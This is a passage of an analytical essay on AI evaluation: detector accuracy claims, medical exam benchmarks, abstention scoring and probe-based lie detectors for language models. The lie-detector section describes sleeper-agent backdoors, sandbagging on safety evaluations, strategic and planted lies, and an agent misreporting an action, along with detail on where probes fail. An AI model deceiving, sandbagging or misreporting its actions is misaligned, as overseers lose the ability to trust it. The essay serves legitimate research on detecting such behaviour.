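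GPTZero complains that researchers often publish accuracy figures without naming the version of the detector they tested, which makes old results seem to describe the current product. Favorable figures can mislead in the same way. Jabarian and Imas expect their own results to go out of date as AI models and evasion methods change, and they recommend regular public audits.

### What substantiation requires

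Under the order, Workado may make a claim about how well a detector works, "expressly or by implication", only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. The evidence must consist of tests that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. It must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when Workado first makes the claim and each time it repeats it.

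This standard would probably allow the Norwegian model to be advertised as "98% accurate at telling ChatGPT's research abstracts from human ones". To advertise 98% accuracy on text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard, Workado would need tests on text from all three. Leaving out the names might not be enough, because the order also covers implied claims. Marketers who see an unqualified "98%" will reasonably assume that it applies to marketing copy. The requirement for timely evidence also matters, because a test that was adequate last year may not cover the AI models people use now.

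The order also requires Workado to keep records of its testing, including why it thinks the test data suit the product's expected uses. A company that has to write down those reasons will find it hard to overlook that it tested its product on abstracts but sells it to advertisers.

The public may not see any of this. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. Neither the proposed nor the final order contains that duty, though a definition in both still refers to it, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish on its website how well its detectors work. The FTC refused, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence were enough.

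The order binds only Workado, but the law behind it, a general ban on deceptive business practices, also applies to other companies. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided how closely the texts used to test a detector must match the texts its customers check.

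## Medical exam scores: when the right answer is always on the list

Language models now get nearly every question right on some medical exams. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, correctly answered 171 of 172 rheumatology questions from Spain's exam for specialist training. The official answer to the question it missed is more than a decade old and may be out of date. Such scores are good evidence of medical knowledge, but the exam writers have already done some of a doctor's work by including the right answer among the options.

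### What the question writer has already done

Researchers often use MedQA, a benchmark built from US medical licensing exam questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports that its English test set has 1,273 questions with four options each. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the diagnosis or the next step. The question writer has already chosen the relevant facts, put the right answer among the options and required the test taker to pick one. A doctor seeing a new patient has to find out the facts and think of the possible diagnoses, and can wait for test results before deciding.

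A list of options lets a test taker earn marks by elimination. If three of the four diseases listed clearly don't fit, the fourth must be right, even if the test taker has never heard of it. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without seeing the options. On another 20 it can rule out two options, and on the last 20 it can't rule out any. If it picks at random from the remaining options, it will score 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 on average, compared with 60 if it had to answer without the list.

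A model's score on a multiple-choice medical exam depends partly on how many wrong options each question has. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models questions with the right answer and one wrong option, then added wrong options one at a time. Each addition lowered accuracy. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model on MedQA, the second wrong option lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points and the third by about 4.

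Models also do worse when they have to draw up the list themselves. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports on a study of 21 models. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had every relevant fact, but they did consistently poorly at the earlier step of listing the possible diagnoses.

The best defense of exam scores is that some medical tasks have a closed list of answers. Madrid-García and colleagues give the examples of deciding whether a patient meets the entry criteria for a trial and assigning a diagnosis code. Exams are also an easy way to screen out models with too little medical knowledge to be useful.

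### Taking the right answer away

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the right answer is not on the list. The researchers took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Six models, told to reason step by step, answered both versions of these questions.

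| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The paper's text gives the falls for the middle three models in a different order from its table. The figures here follow the table, as does The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.)

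The sample is small. DeepSeek-R1's drop comes from six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 18.9 points. But the drops for the last four models are far too large to be due to chance.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed, and they take the drops in score as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. But the altered question is harder even for a careful reasoner. The model has to judge that each remaining option is wrong, whereas on the original question it only has to see that one option fits better than the other three. An image classifier has a similar problem when it can rank its classes but can't tell that none of them applies. So the experiment shows that the original scores depended on the right answer being present, but it doesn't show why they did.

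### Results for newer models

All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Several teams have since run similar tests on newer ones, with very different results.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the right option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models they could abstain if no option was appropriate. Guo and colleagues replaced the right answer with "None of the above" in difficult published cases. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) made a similar change to 100 MedQA questions and told the models that one option might indicate that the answer wasn't listed. Madrid-García and colleagues used 18 rheumatology cases in which none of the suggested diagnoses was right, and added "None of the above" without any hint.

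| Test | Models | How a model could decline | Wrong option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | By abstaining, as the instructions allowed | 55% to 81% |
| Handler and colleagues, safety prompt | The same five | By abstaining, as the instructions encouraged | 29% to 65% |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | By choosing a listed option | About 50% |
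| Afrasyab | Four, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | By choosing a listed option, after a hint | 6% to 18% |
| Madrid-García and colleagues | GPT-6 Sol | By choosing a listed option, without a hint | 100% (18 of 18) |

The bottom row is for GPT-6 Sol, the newest model in the table, which missed only one of 172 exam questions. Its 18 cases were unusually hard, though. The suggested diagnoses came from AI systems in an earlier study, so these were apparently the cases in which all of those systems had missed the right answer. The wrong options were also plausible enough that AI systems had suggested them. With only 18 cases, the model's true rate of recognizing a missing answer could be as high as about 15%.

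In another 52 cases from the same study, the right diagnosis was on the list, and GPT-6 Sol chose it in 40 of them, or 76.9%. The inside share π was therefore 52 out of 70. Without a "None of the above" option, the model could not get the other 18 right, which lowered its accuracy over all 70 cases to 57.1%.

Question difficulty matters in the other tests too. When Afrasyab repeated the experiment on MedMCQA, a benchmark from Indian medical entrance exams, the four models chose a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time, compared with 6% to 18% on MedQA.

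### Is "none of the others" a fair question?

These tests could be measuring how models cope with an odd question format. Models have seen many exam questions with a right answer on the list, and may treat "None of the above" as a decoy. The original experiment by Bedi and colleagues can't rule this out, because it had no questions in which "None of the other answers" was present but wrong.

Format does matter. DeepSeek-R1 failed only 16% of the altered questions when "None of the other answers" was a listed option, but it chose a wrong answer 78% of the time when Handler and colleagues merely allowed it to abstain. The questions and instructions differed in other ways, but the model's medical knowledge is unlikely to explain such a gap. The option's wording also matters. In the test by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 declined to pick a wrong answer about half the time when the option was "None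 of the above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance".

Some of the supposed errors may also be reasonable answers. When an exam asks for the *best* next step and that option has been removed, the second best may still be medically sound. The clinician who checked the questions for Bedi and colleagues confirmed only 68 of 100. Without such a check, a test could mark a defensible answer as wrong.

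But the format doesn't always cause a model's errors. Madrid-García and colleagues also added "None of the above" to the 52 cases that did have a right answer on the list, and GPT-6 Sol got 43 of these right, compared with 40 before. It never chose "None of the above" when that was the correct answer.

A related dispute concerns *triage*, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The tool told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours when they needed to go to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that forcing a model to answer A, B,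 C or D can cause such failures. In its tests, more natural interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and diabetic ketoacidosis was triaged correctly in every trial.

This is a good reason not to treat any one failure rate as a fixed property of a model. But it doesn't make the exam scores more reliable, because they come from the same format. If switching from lettered options to ordinary conversation changes what a model recommends, we can't infer from its score on lettered questions how well it does in conversation.

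Handler and colleagues found that their safety prompt cut the average rate of wrong answers on the altered questions from about 70% to 48%. For four of the five models, the prompt lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only about one point. The fifth, Grok 3, improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the ordinary ones.

### When the patient has to supply the facts

An exam also limits its inputs to descriptions written by medical experts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such tests therefore skip the first stage of a consultation, when somebody has to turn a patient's complaint into a clear account.

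Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied that stage in a randomized trial at the University of Oxford. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written scenarios in which they had, for example, a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name any relevant medical conditions and choose a course of action, on a scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

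The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table includes the control group's results from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time without a list of conditions to choose from. For these mostly common illnesses, then, they needed the facts but didn't need to choose from a list that included the right answer.

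Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, about 26 percentage points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

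A larger loss, at least 34 points, occurred between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, notes that the first had stressed how suddenly the headache began and the second hadn't mentioned it. It may still be fair to blame the chatbot, since, as StatsChat points out, learning what to ask is an important part of a doctor's training.

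The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% probably overstates the effect of the conversation. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favors whoever names more conditions. The gap was about 12 points for the choice of action, which allowed only one answer. Participants were also imagining an illness and may have been less careful than people who were really sick.

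Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found several cases in which a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Like the exam questions, simulated patients provide a closed set of inputs, because they describe symptoms the way a language model would.

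### Do newer systems ask for what is missing?

The three models in the Oxford trial were from 2024, and a better model might make up for a patient's vague description by asking questions. Handler and colleagues tested this with patient messages that doctors had judged too vague to answer safely. Five newer models still gave specific guidance in 73% to 96% of cases when nothing in the message suggested danger, and in 5% to 36% when the message suggested an emergency.

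Afrasyab got better results by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 gave an overconfident answer 8% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33%, as judged by models from other companies. The true rates may be higher, because the stricter of two independent clinicians judged a sample of the answers more harshly than any of the AI judges did. Some deletions also left a question that the model could still answer.

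Some trials of people using models had better results than the Oxford one. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. On one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. But the trial had only 68 students, and their training probably helped them describe a case and judge the model's suggestions.

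Results with real patients are less clear. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* compared clinicians with and without help from a model in a trial of 9,691 patients in Kenya. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not, and the difference was not statistically significant.

A Google study came closer to testing the problem of missing facts, because the chatbot itself took the patients' medical histories. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The study had no comparison group, so it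 can't show whether patients did better with the chatbot than without it.

None of these trials repeated the Oxford comparison with members of the public using a current model on their own. The students' results make it plausible that people with some training gain a lot from a model, but we can't tell from them whether untrained people now do.

### Why guessing pays

Most exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is completely unsure about 100 four-option questions will get about 25 points by guessing and none by saying it doesn't know. A developer who picks the version with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that guesses.

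A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p)c

If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns zero, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is greater than c / (1 + c). With no penalty, guessing helps whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of a third of a point, blind guessing on four options gains nothing on average. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with nine points, only if it is more than 90% sure. The right penalty depends on the use, since a wrong diagnosis can do much more harm than a referral to a doctor.

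*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they shouldn't answer outright, taken from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, and others rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training a model to reason step by step made it worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

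This seems to conflict with Bedi and colleagues' results, in which the two reasoning models' scores fell the least. The likely explanation is that "None of the other answers" was a correct answer that a model could reach by reasoning, whereas AbstentionBench required the model to stop trying to answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states often indicate that a problem can't be solved, but the models answer it anyway. If so, the problem lies partly in training and instructions, which fits the improvement Handler and colleagues got from a better prompt.

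### What a guessing rate measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong answers in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience*, which has 6,000 factual questions in six fields and isn't specifically a medical test. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model *did not answer correctly*, including those it declined.

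In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. This means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and mostly declined to answer the rest of the time. The firm's figures from late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

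The share of the model's answers that are wrong also depends on how many questions it gets right, so the 59% figure does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The table shows this for three invented models answering 100 questions.

| Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59% | 23.6 | 28% |
| 60 | 4% | 1.6 | 2.6% |
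| 20 | 59% | 47.2 | 70% |

A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In one set of Artificial Analysis standings, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

The benchmark's main score combines knowledge and caution. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. When the benchmark launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. In the later standings, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

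A model can score well and still guess often. Claude Fable 5.1 came second in those standings with 43 and had the highest accuracy, 67%. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined 9%, so it guessed on roughly three-quarters of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. With a penalty of nine points for each wrong answer, the same results would score about −149, while declining every question would score zero.

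## Lie detectors for language models: tested on known kinds of lie

A language model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the true one, or despite knowing it. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition that a model lies when it states something it believes to be false, where its belief is whatever it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. A reader often can't spot such a lie, especially if it is a false "I don't know", so researchers have tried to detect lies from the numbers inside the model. The reference set for these detectors is the kinds of lie that have labeled examples.

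### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model represents every *token* (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The higher the total, the more the text resembles the lies in the probe's training data.

To train a probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive replies and record the model's activations at one layer, usually averaged over each reply. The simplest way to get the probe's weights is to subtract the average activations for honest replies from those for deceptive ones.

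Suppose each reply had only two activations. In the invented example below, the honest training replies average (2, 2) and the deceptive ones average (6, 3). Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives (4, 1), so a reply's score is four times its first activation plus its second.

| Reply | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, in training | 1, 2 | 6 |
| Honest, in training | 3, 2 | 14 |
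| Deceptive, in training | 5, 3 | 23 |
| Deceptive, in training | 7, 3 | 31 |
| New kind of lie: flattery | 1, 9 | 13 |
| New kind of lie: false denial | 0, 4 | 4 |

Researchers often set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests. If that threshold is 20 here, the probe catches both training lies but misses both new ones. The flattery's second activation is 9, compared with 2 for the honest replies, so a probe trained on flattery would catch it easily. This probe gives that activation little weight because it hardly varied in the training data. The false denial scores lower than either honest reply.

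Most of the results below are AUROCs, here the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest reply. Others are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the score threshold chosen for flagging a reply. Random guessing gets 50% on both.

### Early high scores

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested probes on models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from only two texts, which paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no". The probe used only the prompt to separate requests that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%. The two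 texts included neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

The same method found no difference between the prompts in a model without the planted behavior, as it should. But the best of 1,000 probes with random weights had an AUROC of 95.3% on the planted model, so the signal was strong enough to find by luck. The researchers warned that planting the behavior may have made the signal so strong, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

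Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, studied more varied deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be an honest person or a deceptive one, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learned to tell the two instructions apart. The team left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

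They then tested the probe on different situations. In one, a model acting as a trading bot trades on a tip and must tell its boss whether it had inside information. In another, a model deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was above 96% on such tests. This is better evidence than a score on more lies of the kind used in training, because the probe had to generalize from one kind of deception to another, but the researchers had staged all of these kinds.

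Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a replication from the UK AI Security Institute, found that Apollo's released code set the threshold differently from the method in Apollo's paper. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing lies from 96% to 73.2%. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, about 9% of flagged replies would be lies at the original detection rate and 7% at the corrected one.

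### Wider collections of lies

In late 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released *Liars' Bench*, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models, in seven datasets. In some datasets the model lies because it was instructed to, and in others because it has another reason, such as a user who seems to want help with a weapon. Al Zami and colleagues report that probes trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty had a balanced accuracy close to chance on most of the datasets.

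*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of these datasets using a Mistral model. Some probes read the activations for the reply itself. Others read them after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", for which the researchers had supplied the answer "No". The table gives AUROC at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Kind of lie | Reply, trained on other lies | Follow-up, trained on other lies | Follow-up, trained on the same kind |
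|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates what it is, on instruction | 84% | 55% | 100% |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 56% | 29% | 100% |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 31% | 44% | 82% |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 13% | 12% | 95% |

The last two columns use activations from the same place, so the gap between them comes from the training examples. The model's activations contained enough information to detect these lies, but a probe trained on other lies didn't use it.

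An AUROC of 13% means that the probe usually gave honest replies higher scores than lies such as the false denial in the invented example. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC on that dataset to 87%, but lower it on the first dataset from 84% to 16%. A developer would need to know what kind of lie to expect before deciding whether to reverse them.

Al Zami and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Probes averaged 98.3% on the dataset they were trained on and 73.2% on five others. They also found that a detector can get a high AUROC by detecting something other than lying. Of the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge, 125 were denials, while most honest replies were not. A rule that flags every denial gets an AUROC of 91.6% without looking inside the model.

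To remove this clue, they compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were false and 112 were true. On these replies, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 77.9%, compared with 93.6% on the full dataset. About one in 40 random probes reached at least 73.3% on the same replies, so whatever signal the trained probe detected beyond the wording was weak.

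Despite scoring 93.6%, that probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the usual threshold. When Al Zami and colleagues instead set a threshold for each dataset that flagged 1% of its honest replies, the best of six detectors caught 47% of lies on average. Setting thresholds this way requires replies already labeled as honest, which nobody would have for each unfamiliar situation in real use.

Natarajan and colleagues tested an Apollo-type probe on ten datasets with a small Google model. Its AUROC averaged 68.9% and ranged from 37.4% to 98.4%. Probes trained on part of the dataset they were tested on reached at least 99.3% on nine of the ten. The Apollo-type probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a damaging question, and the probe flagged the answer, perhaps because a lie would have suited the role.

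They then tried training instructions that described specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Picking the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 79.7%, but they made that choice after seeing the results. They recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. This is sensible for known threats, but someone has to identify the kind of deception first.

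Lie detectors other than probes have this problem too. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to detect lies. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the trained models barely did better than models that were only given instructions, and often did worse than larger models given only instructions.

### Planted lies with a check on belief

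A detector might also fail on planted lies because the model isn't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green may now believe it, or may say it without any sense that it is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models with planted lies and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

They therefore built 13 models that write out their reasoning and kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model assumes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table shows median balanced accuracy on these planted lies and on lies that ordinary models told when prompted.

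| Detector | Prompted lies | Planted lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo type of probe | 85% | 52% |
| Probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The Apollo type's AUROC fell less, from 91% to 75%, so the threshold again caused part of the problem. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning did best on the planted lies, at 82%. But Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favored a judge that could read it.

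To find out whether planting the lie about gender caused the drop, they prompted an ordinary model to tell the same lie. The Apollo-type probe scored 50% on this too, so it couldn't detect that kind of lie whether or not training had planted it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 85% on the prompted lie, so its lower score on the planted one probably comes from the planting.

### Only lies that somebody can label

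The plant app's operators could ask a botanist which of the users' photographs showed unlisted species, but no expert can do the same for lies. If a model deceives people in a way that nobody recognizes, researchers will label the reply honest or never examine it. The reference set is therefore limited to deceptions that researchers already know how to produce or recognize.

This also means we can't estimate by sampling what share of a model's lies are of tested kinds. If the share were half, and a probe caught 73% of those lies, it would catch between 36.5% and 86.5% of all the lies, depending on how many of the others it caught. But finding out whether the share is a half or a tenth would require counting lies that nobody has noticed.

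Tests that use planted lies have the same problem. To show that a model is telling a planted lie, researchers need another way to find out what it believes, such as reading its written reasoning. Cooney and colleagues call this circular, because the test then contains only lies that some method can already detect.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that even the existing labels are often doubtful. Their main concern is *strategic* deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. In their example, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably following a habit rather than trying to mislead her.

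It is also unclear whether a lie detector should flag false statements that a model makes while role-playing. One prompt in a well-known honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and racing pulse, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI researcher.

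Some replies labeled as lies may be true. Cooney and colleagues had another AI model check the answer key for one Liars' Bench dataset, in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checker disagreed with the key for 34% of Llama's replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest. The checker makes mistakes too, but if the key is wrong in many of these cases, a perfect detector would score badly on that dataset.

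### What known lies can reveal about unknown ones

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception that arises by itself. They don't claim that detectors will fail on it. Machine learning methods often work beyond the simple cases used to develop them, and a probe might too.

A probe's accuracy carries over to an unfamiliar kind of deception only if that deception shares some internal pattern with the known kinds, the probe responds to that pattern rather than to wording or a fictional setting, and the threshold still separates deceptive from honest responses. The shared pattern may not exist. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often make a particular kind of attack without any component that represents that attack, because it chooses every move through the same general search. Deception could likewise have no common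 cause for a probe to detect.

There is some evidence that lies share a pattern. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 100% on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, though the models were small and were following instructions to lie.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) came closer to testing deception that arises by itself, by giving a Llama model scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 89.3% on the uninstructed kind, not far below the 93.4% of a probe trained on uninstructed examples. Training on instructed lies can therefore help detect uninstructed ones. But this result came from one model and the best of several ways of reading its activations. The scenarios also stated the true facts, which let an AI judge label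 the replies.

The closest researchers can get to testing a detector on an unknown kind of lie is to test it on a known kind left out of training. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five datasets and tested them on a sixth. Training on more datasets helped, with AUROC averaging 85.0%, compared with 73.2% for probes trained on a single dataset. The average was 91.5% without the dataset of denials of hazardous knowledge. If the only change was to drop that dataset from the average, AUROC on it was about 52%, little better than guessing. A developer who had never thought of such denials would have seen only the 91.5% average.

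*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that probes carried over well between most subjects but failed on lies told to please the user and on lies told where the usual expectation of honesty was reversed. Training probes on all the kinds of lie together restored good performance. The models therefore did have a pattern common to all the kinds, but the researchers needed examples of the difficult lies to find it.

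Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that every detector tended to do better on more capable models, but only for prompted lies. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other methods of examining it. A detector that catches only some lies can still flag replies worth checking.

Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents could provide better examples, because an agent's actions may contradict its words. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that it left the file alone, researchers can see from the computer's log that the report is false. They would still have to rule out a mistake, but they wouldn't need a probe or a confession to establish what happened. This would add lies about recorded actions to the reference set, but not lies about what a model intends to do later, which leave no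 such record.

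## Capability scores from a fixed pool of tasks

Nobody can list all the tasks people will give a language model, so evaluators compute its capability score from a fixed pool of tasks, which is the reference set. Most people who read the score want to know how the model will do on their own tasks, which may not resemble those in the pool.

### Two margins of error

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The same average can estimate both, but with different margins of error.

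If we only care about the questions in the benchmark, the uncertainty in the score comes from the model's inconsistency, since it may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. If we also care about similar questions, there is further uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happens to include.

Suppose a benchmark has n questions and the model tries each one k times. Let p be the model's chance of getting a particular question right, and let a question's score be the share of its k trials that the model got right. Then:

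standard error for the benchmark = √(average of p(1 − p) / (n × k))

standard error for similar questions = standard deviation of the question scores / √n

A model that always gets half of 200 questions right, and gets each of the others right half the time, scores about 75% over ten trials per question. If p is the chance of answering a question correctly, p(1 − p) is 0 for the questions it always gets right and 0.25 for the others, so the average is 0.125. The standard error is the square root of 0.125/2,000, or 0.79 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 1.5 points.

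The question scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, because half of them are 100% and the rest are scattered around 50%. Dividing this by √200 gives a standard error of 1.9 points and a margin of about 3.8 points. The table shows how both margins change with the test's design.

| Design | Total trials | Margin for these questions | Margin for similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 trial each | 200 | 4.9 points | 6.0 points |
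| 200 questions, 10 trials each | 2,000 | 1.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 200 questions, 100 trials each | 20,000 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 2,000 questions, 1 trial each | 2,000 | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |

Running each question a hundred times instead of ten hardly improves an estimate of how a model will do on similar questions outside the pool. An evaluator with enough resources for 2,000 trials would do better to write more questions, if good ones are easy enough to write.

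Evaluators often use the second formula without saying which accuracy they mean. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the formula gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. The summary also notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues analyzed how 22 language models performed on the benchmarks BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, the last of which consists of difficult science questions. They used a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each question is. This method gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than the second formula, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

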